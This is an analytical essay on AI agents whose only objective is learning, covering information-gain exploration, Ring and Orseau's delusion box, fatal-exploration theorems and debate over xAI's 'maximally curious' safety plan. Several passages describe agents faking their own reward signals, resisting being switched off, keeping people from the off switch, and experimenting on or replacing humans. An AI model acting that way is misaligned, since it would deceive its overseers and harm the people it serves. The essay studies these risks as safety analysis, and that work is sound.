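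Reward-free exploration can't skip facts that seem trivial, because the later goal could be to measure sand. A learner that has to be ready for any goal must learn about every state it can reach. It needs more samples, by a factor of S (the number of states), because nobody tells it in advance which facts will matter.

An agent can explore methodically before it has a task, but its designers have still given it an objective, which is to be ready for whatever task comes. This objective is less arbitrary than counting bits, since it favours knowledge that could change some decision. But it gets its purpose from those decisions, so if nobody will ever give the agent a task, being ready for one serves no further purpose.

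### Choosing how much to learn

An agent that knows its goal can still have too much to learn. Someone who wants a good dinner in a large city, for example, doesn't compare every restaurant. *Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) presents a method for an agent to choose what to learn by weighing how much information a learning target requires against how much reward the agent gives up by settling for that target.

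They take the idea from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with compression. An engineer who compresses a photograph wants to use as few bits as possible while keeping the distortion below some limit. In Arumugam and Van Roy's method, the "photograph" is the environment, the compressed version is the action the agent is trying to identify, and the distortion is the reward the agent loses by taking that action in place of the best one. The agent looks for the target that minimises

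bits needed to identify the target + β × expected loss of reward

The number β sets how much weight the agent gives to lost reward. For example, suppose there are 1,024 levers in two rows of 512. One lever, equally likely to be any of the 1,024, always gives a reward of 10. The other levers in its row give 9, and those in the other row give nothing. The agent can aim for the best lever, for any lever in the good row, or for nothing in particular.

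| Target | Bits needed | Expected loss per pull |
|---|---|---|
| The best lever | 10 | 0 |
| Any lever in the good row | 1 | about 1 |
| Any lever at all | 0 | about 5.5 |

The first bit of information reduces the loss by about 4.5 points per pull, and the next nine together reduce it by only about 1 more. If β is 5, the total is 10 for finding the best lever, about 6 for finding the good row and about 27.5 for learning nothing, so the agent should aim for the good row. If β is 20, the totals are 10, about 21 and about 110, so the agent should look for the best lever. The actual method also considers targets that leave part of the choice to chance.

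The ideal target depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't yet know, so the agent can't calculate the target just once at the start. At each step, it draws a set of possible environments from its current beliefs and uses the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, a standard procedure for compression problems, to find the best trade-off across them. It then picks one of those environments at random and chooses an action that suits the target in that environment. When β is very large, this amounts to Thompson sampling, in which the agent always aims for the best action.

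In this method, the agent's only reason to learn, and its reason to stop, come from its goal. If the goal disappeared, so that every lever gave the same reward, no action would lose any reward, and the target that needs the least information would need none. The agent would therefore learn nothing, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent in the same room would keep learning whatever else it could about the levers.

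### Does an agent with a goal need curiosity as well?

If an agent can calculate what information is worth to it, a separate desire to learn may seem redundant. Nate Soares, who writes on AI safety, argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that people confuse three things: curiosity as a pleasure we value for its own sake, curiosity as a drive that evolution gave us, and the useful behaviour that curiosity leads to. An AI that pursues difficult goals probably has to notice surprises and investigate them until it understands, but it could do so because it has worked out that understanding will help, without valuing investigation for its own sake.

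In a related argument, the essayist Gwern Branwen suggests in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that curiosity is useful only under certain conditions. The world has to be unpredictable enough that an agent can't be born with the right behaviour, but predictable enough for learning to help. The agent also needs a memory, some way to use what it learns, and a life long enough to make the effort worthwhile. He thinks this is why plants aren't curious and the young are more curious than the old.

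Many artificial agents don't face the constraints that animals do. A kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can give it a copy of an adult cat's brain, but engineers can copy a trained network into every new robot cat. Robots can also pool their experience or learn from recordings of people. Gwern suggests that a large fleet might explore best if each robot were the opposite of curious. For example, if ore could be in any of eight valleys, eight robots could each act as though certain of a different valley and dig there until they succeeded or broke down. The fleet would find the ore even though no robot looked for evidence against its own belief.

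He adds that an agent that acts optimally under uncertainty may look curious without valuing information for its own sake. It would stop investigating once the answer couldn't affect its reward, even if an observer expected it to continue.

Nagel agrees that an agent can learn a great deal without curiosity. Her example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It became superhuman without any reward for learning. But AlphaZero had access to the whole board, and games averaged about 40 moves a side, so it soon got feedback on how well it had played. Animals see only a small part of their surroundings, and their food is scarce and may take a long series of actions to reach.

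She points to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game set in a labyrinth of 99 rooms. To earn the first points, the player has to climb ladders and ropes, jump over a skull and pick up a key. According to one estimate, random actions achieve this about once in 500,000 attempts. An average person scores about 4,700. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, scored nothing after a million rounds of training on the game's score alone, although it was superhuman at many other Atari games. Agents with a curiosity reward do well at Montezuma's Revenge.

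Nagel also cites the psychologist Gianluca Baldassarre, who suggests that curiosity gives animals skills they can later combine to get food. In one experiment, rats had to escape from a noisy remote-controlled car through a concealed exit. Rats raised with toys and tunnels escaped within three minutes, but rats raised in bare cages did not. None of them had learned about the exit in order to escape, because they first met the car in the test. The comparison doesn't isolate curiosity, though, since the cages also differed in how much exercise and stimulation they offered.

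Soares's argument concerns minds that can work out that information is useful, so MuZero's failure doesn't refute it. A planner that saw even a 1 per cent chance of finding 4,000 points beyond the skull would expect 40 points from going there and none from staying put, so it would go there even without a curiosity reward. MuZero also plans, but it learns its model of the game from its own experience. If nothing it has tried has earned a point, the model gives it no reason to prefer the ladder to the wall.

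The disagreement is therefore largely about where an agent gets the idea that a reward might be there. Nagel's animals have to acquire much of their knowledge within one lifetime, and a taste for surprise starts them learning before they know how the knowledge will be useful. Gwern's artificial agents can get their knowledge from elsewhere. The figure of one in 500,000 comes from Tim Salimans and Richard Chen, who trained a program to play Montezuma's Revenge from a single human demonstration. Because a person had already found the key, the program didn't need to be curious about what lay beyond the skull.

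A reader who replied to Soares accepted that a superintelligent planner could decide to investigate to further its goals, but asked how a designer would get such a planner. The reader expected powerful AI systems to have a drive to learn by default, because rewarding curiosity is an effective way to train them. Gwern offered GPT-4 as a counterexample, since it did well although its developers built no such drive into its design. It learned from text written by people, at least some of whom were curious.

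Even where a curiosity reward works, it also encourages an agent to learn irrelevant facts. Suppose a designer gives the treasure hunter a bonus of 0.5 points for every bit it learns, on top of the prize. Looking behind the doors is now worth 5.5 points, and lifting the cup is worth 0.5. If each action loses the hunter 0.3 points, it will do both, although the coin has no bearing on the prize. The designer can reduce the bonus as the agent gains experience. But if the bonus reaches zero before the agent has another reason to expect points beyond the skull, the agent will stop both checking the coin and looking for the key.

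## Would a pure learner protect itself, and would it spare people?

A pure learner values everything other than learning, including its own survival, only for the learning it makes possible, just as a reward-seeker values learning only for the reward it brings.

### Survival, energy and instruments

A planner that seeks to learn considers what an action will let it learn later as well as what it will learn immediately. An agent that is destroyed, or shut in a sealed room where it can never see anything new, can learn nothing more. An agent that looks far enough ahead therefore has a reason to avoid both outcomes, provided it still has something to learn elsewhere. Orseau and colleagues showed that their information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

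The answer depends on how learning is measured. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau warns that an agent that tries to predict all its possible futures might jump into a trap on purpose, for the same reason that an agent rewarded for accurate predictions would stay in a dark room. He also points out that an agent can foresee something like its own death if its sensors and motors are part of the world. It can predict that a falling anvil would crush them and that it would receive no information afterwards.

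Energy gives a learner more steps, and instruments give it more ways to use them. Neither can reduce what the learner expects to learn from its best plan, because expected information gain is never negative and the learner can ignore an instrument it doesn't need. In the world with two levers and a corridor, an agent with four steps could learn 3 bits and an agent with five could learn all 4. A battery that provides a fifth step therefore lets the agent learn 1 more bit, and one that provides a sixth adds nothing. Suppose there is also a telescope at the start of the corridor. Picking it up takes one step, and using it to read the symbol takes another. An agent with three steps can learn 4 bits with the telescope but only 1 without it. An agent with five steps doesn't need the telescope, because it can already learn all 4 bits.

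So a pure learner seeks resources only while it has something left to learn. In this small world it soon runs out of things to learn, but an agent with a large model class could keep seeking better telescopes for a very long time.

Survival has a limited value too. Suppose a door next to the levers hides one of 32 equally likely pictures, and opening it shows the picture and then destroys the agent. With six steps, the agent should learn the digit and the symbol first and open the door on the last step, for a total of 9 bits. It delays its destruction only because it has other things to learn first. Leike and Hutter define knowledge-seeking agents that maximise what they learn up to a fixed final step, and such an agent has no reason to survive beyond that step.

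The result about traps concerns an ideal agent that calculates with exact probabilities. The rest is an argument from the formula, and it doesn't show how hard a trained neural network would work to keep itself running.

### A box that fakes the evidence

An agent that can tamper with its own senses might not need to explore at all. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box", a device that sits between an agent and the world and can alter everything the agent observes. At first the box passes on each observation unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to show anything. Ring and Orseau ask what four kinds of agent would do with it.

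A reward-seeker receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can set the box to report the maximum reward at every step. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will do this at the latest when

probability that the box exists > 1 ÷ (2 − average reward without the box)

where rewards range from 0 to 1. If the agent earns 0.5 per step by honest work, it will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent with a goal that it checks by observation, such as seeing the view from a summit, will have the box show it the view if that is quicker than climbing. An agent that wants to predict its observations will have the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict. These last two agents have to blind themselves to the world, whereas the reward-seeker can falsify the reward and leave the rest of its observations alone.

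The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing by faking its observations. Suppose the robot in the corridor world programs the box to show it a star. It sees a star, as all its hypotheses predicted, so it still gives each of the eight symbols a probability of one eighth and still has 3 bits to learn at the end of the corridor. More generally, running a program on an observation can't add information about whatever produced it, a standard result in information theory. Orseau explains in the interview that an agent can't introduce new knowledge into the world because it already knows what it would introduce.

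Ring and Orseau present most of this as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker applies to a version that already knows which environment it is in, and they expect the learning version to eventually behave the same way. They claim only that the knowledge-seeker won't use the box consistently, since it might use the box for a while to find out how it works. Their agent was designed before the correction for noise, so a detuned television could hold its attention forever. Orseau accepts that one could call this self-delusion.

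The box changes what the agent observes, but not its memory. If the robot could erase what it knew about the symbol, it could walk down the corridor and gain the same 3 bits again, like the forgetful neural network that moves between the kitchen and the garage. Ring and Orseau's agent has no reason to do this, because its objective depends only on what it will know at one distant step.

Orseau suspects that knowledge-seeking is the only non-trivial objective that an agent can't satisfy by faking, but there is at least one other candidate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends calculating an agent's utility from its model of the world instead of directly from its observations. An agent that wants a ball to be red would then gain no utility by putting a red filter over its camera, because its model would include the filter. This works only if the model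 is accurate, but an agent with an inaccurate model would also make simpler mistakes, such as the paper's example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

Ring and Orseau then let the world rewrite the agent's program, which makes the agent mortal. A reward-seeker with a delusion box can get the maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact, so under some simplifying conditions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The knowledge-seeker also tries to survive, and danger makes it more timid, but survival isn't enough for it because it learns nothing new just by staying intact.

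Ring and Orseau see this as a reason to think that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. For people living alongside it, such an agent would have both advantages and drawbacks. A reward-seeker in its box mainly needs to stay safe, though it might attack whatever threatens it. The knowledge-seeker is "interested in every part of its environment", including the people in it.

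### When exploration is fatal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a theorem that seems to contradict the idea that a learner protects itself. It concerns reward-seekers that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. This standard compares an agent only with the best possible performance from its current position, so an agent at the bottom of a pit meets it if no agent could do better from there.

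The theorem also depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. If it holds, then for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent eventually loses all recognisable opportunities to bring it about. If the event is the agent's destruction, either something destroys the agent or it ends up unable to destroy itself even if it tried, like a robot locked in a padded cell. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

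The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it keeps passing a cliff, has jumped off 99 times and survived, and never jumps again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximal reward forever after the hundredth jump. An agent that never makes that jump does badly there, which contradicts the assumption that it is optimal in every environment. The same argument applies to every later jump, and to any other plan the agent could carry out from a recurring situation. The agent therefore jumps infinitely often, unless it stops coming to the cliff.

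If each jump has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. An agent with the guarantee can't leave the question open.

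A Bayesian agent can avoid traps because it weighs each possibility by its probability. It can ignore the environment where the hundredth jump leads to heaven if it considers that environment unlikely enough. The theorem is therefore compatible with the 2013 result about traps, since it concerns agents that must do well in every computable environment, however far-fetched, while the knowledge-seeking agent relies on its prior to avoid traps. The proof also doesn't carry over directly to a pure learner, because an environment can give any agent maximal reward, but what counts as information depends on what the agent already believes.

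Relying on a prior can also be dangerous if the prior is wrong. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested reward-seeking agents that chose between levers, one of which could be a trap. Bayesian agents whose prior was badly wrong treated the world as mostly safe, repeatedly pulled the trapped lever and had high rates of catastrophe. An infra-Bayesian agent, which plans for the worse case instead of assigning probabilities to whether the world is safe or risky, behaved more cautiously.

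A pure learner with the same kind of prior would make the same kind of mistake. Even one with good beliefs may eventually test a suspected trap once it has little left to learn safely, as may one with a dogmatic prior. A reward-seeker, by contrast, can stay cautious forever. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or perhaps 0 forever. The second action is worth trying at the start, but if the agent tries it on step 100 and gets nothing, another try is no longer worth the lost reward. A pure learner would keep trying the second action, because it might still learn something from it and has nothing to learn from the first.

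An agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, lies between these cases. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed it to seek reward but to explore like a knowledge-seeking agent. At each step it considers "expeditions" of every length, where an expedition of m steps is the plan that would teach it the most in m steps. It can also continue one that it could have started earlier. The probability of taking the next step of a particular expedition is the smaller of

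1 ÷ (m² × (m + 1)) and η × expected information gain of the expedition

where η is a constant that sets how inquisitive it is. Otherwise it takes the action it expects to earn the most reward. Inq doesn't commit itself to finishing an expedition, so it has to choose to continue at every step. For a three-step expedition, the probability is at most 1/36 each time, so it completes one by these choices alone at most once in 46,656 attempts. Committing to long expeditions would make its reward collapse again and again.

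Inq's prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount for it to learn, and its probability of exploring falls towards zero. It still explores enough to be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, provided it doesn't become more and more far-sighted. Lattimore and Hutter's earlier proof that no agent could achieve this applies only to deterministic agents.

Because it has the guarantee, Inq is one of the agents that end up destroyed or incapacitated. Its design suggests why exploring like a knowledge-seeker doesn't protect it. When Inq evaluates a three-step expedition, it counts only what it would learn in those three steps, so a trap at the end doesn't make the expedition less attractive. When deciding whether to explore, Inq also doesn't subtract the reward it might lose. A pure learner with a long horizon would count as a loss everything that the trap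 would prevent it from learning.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that a safe agent should leave exploration to someone else. Their proposed agent, Mentee, hands control to a mentor whenever it expects to learn enough from what the mentor does. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. A pure learner could similarly protect itself by having someone else test a suspected trap and report back. But it would have no reason to send a robot instead of a person unless it expected to learn more that way.

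### Are people interesting enough to keep?

Elon Musk started the AI company xAI in 2023 and proposed to make its AI safe by making it "maximally curious". He argued that such an AI would side with humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* reports that he repeated the claim in 2026, favoring curiosity over guardrails and kill switches.

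Musk gave a longer version of the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. To understand the universe, an AI has to exist, so it will want intelligence to last and spread. It will also be curious about where humanity is going. If it eliminated people, it would lose that information and gain only a tiny increase in the number of identical robots. Musk doesn't claim that this is certain. He also doesn't expect people to control something vastly more intelligent than they are, so they would depend on it finding them interesting.

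The first step matches what we can derive for a pure learner, at least as far as its own survival is concerned. It would want other intelligent beings to survive only if it could learn from them. The part about people comes down to a comparison. A pure learner should leave people alone if

what it expects to learn from people > what it expects to learn by using their resources for something else

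People's resources could add a lot to what a very large AI learns, even if Musk is right that the proportional difference would be small. Suppose the AI's other instruments bring in 10 million bits a day, and using people's land and energy would increase this by 0.1%. People would then have to teach it more than 10,000 bits a day to be worth keeping.

Whether a pure learner would find people more interesting than rocks, as Elon Musk has argued, depends on how it measures learning. If it seeks surprise, it would find a screen of static more interesting than a city. If it seeks information gain, the answer depends on its prior, and a learner that considers a thousand theories of Martian geology equally likely may prefer to study rocks. Musk's ranking fits best with compression progress, which rewards the learner for finding patterns that improve its predictions. The AI would soon be able to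 predict most of what rocks do and could never predict static, while people have patterns that take a long time to work out.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, objected that humans also try to understand the universe but haven't helped chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that we have set up protected areas for them. A reserve for people is a modest hope, and even that may be more than a learner needs. If it learns about people in general from each person much as it would learn about a coin's bias from each flip, the millionth person adds far less to its knowledge than the first.

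Patel also asked why the AI wouldn't find something else more interesting than people, such as a million different kinds of robot. A defender of Musk could borrow Orseau's point about the delusion box and reply that the AI would already know a good deal about any robot it had designed, whereas it didn't design people. But this reply works only for a learner that can foresee everything its designs will do, and a real AI could build robots whose behaviour it couldn't predict.

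### Flies, rats and simulations

Scott Alexander made several objections to Musk's original plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). His first is that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. He also argues that an AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or might make half of humanity suffer and keep the other half as a control group.

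The best reply is probably that experiments disturb what they study. An AI that wants to know how a free society develops has to leave one free, and killing its subjects would prevent it from learning anything more from them. This reply assumes that the AI mostly wants to predict how people will behave if left alone. Alexander's objection assumes only that it seeks information about people in general, and under that assumption his argument is stronger. Suppose the AI has two equally likely theories about how a town behaves in a famine, and both make the same predictions about a town with plenty of food. Watching the well-fed town would give 0 bits of information about which theory is right, and starving it would give 1. An AI that wanted to know both how people behave when left alone and how they behave under experiment would have a use for Alexander's control group.

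Even if the AI wanted to see people flourish, it might lose interest once it understood how they flourish. Alexander points out that scientists have built colonies of happy rats, learned what happened, and gone back to less pleasant experiments. After a thousand years of human flourishing, he suggests, the AI might prefer to replace people with sentient lizards. The proof for Inq supports his point, because an agent whose prior has finite entropy has only a finite amount to learn.

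A defender could reply that people keep inventing things, so there may be too much to learn from them for the AI ever to get near the end. Killing everybody is also irreversible, so an AI that thought it might have missed something would have a reason to wait. But a very large, finite amount to learn isn't enough to protect people if the AI can learn faster from another subject, and an AI that wanted to keep its options open might decide that frozen embryos and a good library were sufficient. Only an agent seeking surprise or novelty would find people interesting without limit, and a machine that generated new images would also hold its interest indefinitely. An agent seeking information gain would ignore whatever part of human behaviour it took to be pure chance.

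Alexander's third objection is that the AI might not need real people. It could dissect a few thousand, work out the general principles, and run simulations that take little computing power. The computer game SimCity, for example, represents its citizens by little more than their preferences about traffic. He predicts that the AI would scan everyone, get rid of the originals and experiment on the copies.

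The delusion box again suggests a reply. A simulation contains only what the AI has put into it, so an ideal Bayesian learner would gain no information about people by running one. It would have to consult real people about anything it didn't already know. But this reply assumes that the agent has already drawn every conclusion from its evidence. A real AI would have to run the simulation to find out what followed from its data, and could learn a lot by doing so on a measure such as compression progress. Even for the ideal learner, the reply provides a reason to scan people thoroughly, but not necessarily to keep them afterwards. The AI would have this reason to spare people only as long as the scans left out something that it wanted to know and could learn only from the originals.

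Alexander also worries about definitions of curiosity that work well in training and go wrong later. An AI whose objective is to know the position of every atom in the solar system might destroy the solar system, because it could be completely certain about an empty one. The robot with the eight balls could make the same mistake. If its objective is to be certain what colour the balls are now, it can paint them all red without looking, which reduces its uncertainty about their present colours from 8 bits to zero. Painting them would destroy the evidence it needs if its objective were to learn what colours they were when it arrived. A designer who measures learning by how little uncertainty remains about the present therefore rewards the AI for making the world simpler. That could include removing people, because they are among the hardest things in the world to predict.

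Musk himself doesn't seem to rely on curiosity alone. He told Patel that he would impress on Grok, xAI's model, that humanity is its "daddy" and that it should expand human consciousness, which is a goal in addition to curiosity. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls Musk's ideas about setting goals for AI confused, but credits him for admitting that people would not stay in control. Mowshowitz also quotes Rob Bensinger, who denies that humanity's only chance is for an AI to consider people worth taking along.

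Whether anyone could reliably give an AI either goal is a separate problem. Alexander would prefer an AI that follows orders, since its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began to dissect people. An order would give a pure learner no reason to stop. If it expected to learn more by continuing, it would avoid being switched off as it would avoid anything else that permanently ended its learning, and it would try to keep people away from the off switch.

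## Would anyone build an agent that only learns?

A pure learner is hard to sell and hard to switch off because its owner can't order it to do a task or to stop. But the objection that nobody would build one contains three claims: that pure learners don't exist, that nobody has a reason to run one at scale, and that nobody could give a capable system exactly this objective. These claims are separate, since a laboratory could run a pure learner that no company would buy, and a company might want one without knowing how to make it.

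### Learning first and working later

Agents that only learn already exist, at least on a small scale. Aslanides built a knowledge-seeking agent whose only objective was information gain, and ran it in a maze to find out how such an agent behaves.

Researchers also build agents that only explore at first and receive tasks later. Keller and colleagues compared 24 intrinsic rewards this way. In one test, a simulated two-legged robot explored for a million steps, on intrinsic reward alone, in an environment normally used to teach it to stand. The researchers then tested policies for standing, walking and running that had been trained entirely inside the robot's world model, before the robot had practised any of these tasks. With the best intrinsic rewards, these policies matched or nearly matched the performance of an agent trained on the task itself.

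A similar test used a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. The comparison agent had been trained to move a kettle, and the new tasks involved a light switch and a sliding cabinet. Keller and colleagues leave for future work whether exploring in simulation helps a real robot adapt faster.

The researchers trained a new policy for each task, so the pure learner was only a preparatory stage in building agents to do those tasks.

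This preparation can do harm if it goes on too long. In the crafting game Craftax, Keller and colleagues varied how long the new policy trained inside the fixed world model. Training for up to 50,000 updates improved its first attempts at the game but made it worse at learning from later practice. With 500,000 updates, its first attempts were no better and its later learning was much worse. They suggest that the model was accurate about familiar situations but poor on the steps needed for further progress, so the policy became committed to what it had already learned.

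Companies have a commercial reason to pay for a preparatory phase. Musk told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Tesla can't collect data for Optimus, its humanoid robot, the way it does for its cars, because customers aren't already using millions of the robots. He said Tesla was building an "Optimus Academy", where at least 10,000 robots would practise and test different tasks, alongside millions of simulated ones. This is still a plan, and robots that practise set tasks aren't pure learners. But it shows that a company will pay for a lot of learning if it expects to sell the robots afterwards.

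### What a buyer wants

Shah, who proposed the test of purpose with the two noughts-and-crosses programs, also considers one argument that people will build goal-directed AI, which is that they want AI to help them achieve their goals. Shah points out that this requires only that the person and the machine together pursue a goal. For example, the person could decide each morning what needs doing, and the machine could plan no further than that evening. But if the machine were much more intelligent than the person, the person would probably do best to delegate nearly every decision to it, and the machine could then look goal-directed by itself.

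Another argument is that an agent searching for ways to reach a goal can find methods nobody has thought of. Shah's example is a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. He thinks this is a good argument, because there are few other known ways for an AI to exceed human performance.

He gives less weight to the fact that reinforcement learning trains agents to maximise reward. When he wrote, these agents mostly repeated what had worked before and were trained on one episode at a time. He also isn't much persuaded by the fact that humans are intelligent and have goals, since humans are close to a single case and evolution produced them by a blind search that engineers needn't copy.

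Shah concludes that people would probably build goal-directed systems by default, because the things they want from AI are easy to state as goals. A pure learner also has a goal, but it isn't its owner's goal. In a discussion of the essay, Shah describes an assistant that pursues X while its owner wants X, and Y once the owner wants Y. Such an assistant is useful to anybody, whereas a pure learner would keep learning regardless of what its owner wanted.

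Suppose a drug company has 1,000 compounds and time for 1,000 tests. Each compound independently has a 1 per cent chance of killing a parasite, so testing one on the parasite yields about 0.08 bits of information on average. The company could also check whether a compound glows under ultraviolet light. Each compound independently has an even chance of glowing, so each check yields 1 bit. A pure learner with these beliefs would check all 1,000 compounds for glowing and test none on the parasite. It would gain 1,000 bits, and the company would miss about ten compounds that kill the parasite.

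Companies that automate research still choose the subjects themselves. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, but that "people still set our research priorities".

Agents also cost money to run, even when they do what customers ask. Grok Bot, an agent that researches, shops and schedules for subscribers, had roughly 800,000 paid weekly users in October 2026. Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026) reports that the bot's owner then cut how much each subscriber could use it. Musk said the cost of serving it was "unsustainably high relative to revenue". Observers said the company could earn more by renting the same chips to other AI developers. A pure learner at that scale would cost a similar amount to run and have no subscribers to pay for it.

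Musk has suggested that a bored machine would be a problem for a carmaker. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that there is probably a limit to how much intelligence Tesla should put in a car, because "You don't put Einstein in a car." He was half joking, but buyers do want a car to keep driving to the supermarket when a side street looks more interesting.

### Curiosity at xAI

Even Musk, the best-known advocate of curious AI, now describes curiosity as one aim among several. When he launched xAI, Fortune (2023) reported his plan to build an AI "with the overarching purpose of just trying to understand the universe". But in a January 2026 interview on *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, he named truth, curiosity and a sense of beauty as the three things that matter.

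xAI's documents describe a model trained to work. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the company now also uses the name SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) explains that developers first trained the model on a large body of data, then on examples of good responses, and then by reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". In the part of this training where the model acts as an agent, the tasks were office work, coding, building websites, computer-aided design and speeding up the low-level programs that run on AI chips. The card's contents list tests of factuality and of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but no test of curiosity.

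xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from four months earlier, uses the same phrase about reward signals. Later in the year, the company was training Grok 4.8 by reinforcement learning too. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that engineers had spent considerable time cleaning the examples that help a model follow instructions.

The company also publishes Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that Grok receives before a user's message. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) confirms that xAI regularly releases them in full. In one prompt, for the version that answers posts on the social network X, xAI instructed Grok to be extremely sceptical and to hold to truth-seeking and neutrality. None of this is an instruction to find something out for its own sake.

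Musk mainly uses "truth-seeking" to describe an AI's answers. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Grok should say things that are "correct, not politically correct", and should reason from sound premises. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" while the company pitched it as a tool for coding and other work. An agent can answer truthfully without asking questions of its own, and an agent that only learns has no reason to tell people the truth unless doing so helps it learn.

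The documents don't prove that xAI has never rewarded curiosity. "Synthetic reward signals" could include almost anything, and the company has disclosed little about some parts of its training. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* scored it zero for explaining how it acquires data. Still, Musk has promoted curiosity as a way to make AI safe, so the company would probably mention a curiosity reward if it used one.

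On the Dwarkesh Podcast, when the interviewers called AI companies "labs", Musk corrected them to "revenue maximizing corporations". He predicted that an AI able to do anything a person can do at a computer would give its owner access to trillions of dollars of revenue. His first example was customer service, which he put at about 1 per cent of the world economy. Customer service is close to the opposite of pure learning, because a good agent must keep answering the same question about a lost password.

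### Customers for discovery

Some buyers want knowledge before they know what they will do with it. Governments pay for telescopes and particle colliders whose discoveries may have no use for decades, if ever. A pure learner might suit these buyers better than it would suit a call centre. It would keep looking after a company under pressure to show quarterly results had lost interest, and it might investigate an oddity that no customer had asked about.

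But even these buyers usually choose their questions. Astronomers, for example, generally have to say what they want to observe before a committee gives them time on a large telescope. Exploring without a known goal can also take far more observations than exploring with one, as the work on reward-free exploration showed.

A buyer could avoid this by choosing what the agent is uncertain about. The drug company could measure how every compound glows under ultraviolet light and give the agent the results in advance. The agent would then have nothing to learn from the lamp and would test the compounds on the parasite. It would still be a pure learner, and the company would have a use for it. This works only if the company can foresee the distractions. The agent would also have no reason to help manufacture a drug it had found or to write up its results, so the company would need some way to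 read its beliefs.

This seems to me the wrong conclusion to stretch further than a laboratory, where people can control what there is to learn.

Somebody who wants knowledge may not need an agent. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. A pure learner, by contrast, chooses actions in order to learn, so it has reasons to acquire instruments and avoid being switched off. A system that only explained the evidence people gave it would leave the choice of experiments to them. It might learn more slowly, because a person would have to notice which experiments were worth doing. Many buyers would accept slower learning, which removes much of the reason to build a pure learner.

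### Which curiosity would training produce?

Even someone who wanted a pure learner might not get one. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that developers direct an AI by rewarding some behaviours and punishing others, and that many different objectives fit the same rewards. He imagines that Musk rewards an AI for everything that looks curious. The AI uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity.

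An AI that wants to learn about everything would explore Guatemala, but so would one that is curious only about things that already exist. Alexander suggests that the second AI might forbid people to have children, because children would complicate the world and it has no interest in people who don't exist yet. An AI drawn to complexity, as information theory measures it, would also explore Guatemala, but it might later replace people with random noise, which is more complex by that measure.

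If three objectives predict the same behaviour in every training situation, then by Bayes' rule the training data don't change the odds between them. The odds they had before training depend on which objective the network's design makes easiest to learn. Another million expeditions to Guatemala wouldn't change these odds, so the developers would need situations in which the objectives lead to different behaviour, such as a choice between a ruined city and a screen of static.

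Ten well-chosen situations could narrow 1,024 objectives down to one if each ruled out half of those remaining. But the developers have to think of an objective before they can design a test that excludes it. They also can't safely test what an AI would do with the power to stop people having children.

Alexander's examples are thought experiments, so they show that training could go wrong in this way, not how often it would. The experiments on curiosity rewards give him some support, but it is indirect because they compared agents with different rewards, and his claim is about agents with the same reward. In the code-breaking game that Elmoznino and colleagues used, agents rewarded for surprise did almost perfectly until one colour scrambled the feedback, while agents rewarded for progress could cope with the scrambling. So agents with different curiosity rewards can behave equally well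 until their surroundings change.

Researchers could test Alexander's claim by training many networks on the same curious-looking behaviour, each from different starting values, and then giving them static, dark rooms, and balls they could paint. If nearly all of them had the intended kind of curiosity, training would determine more than he thinks.

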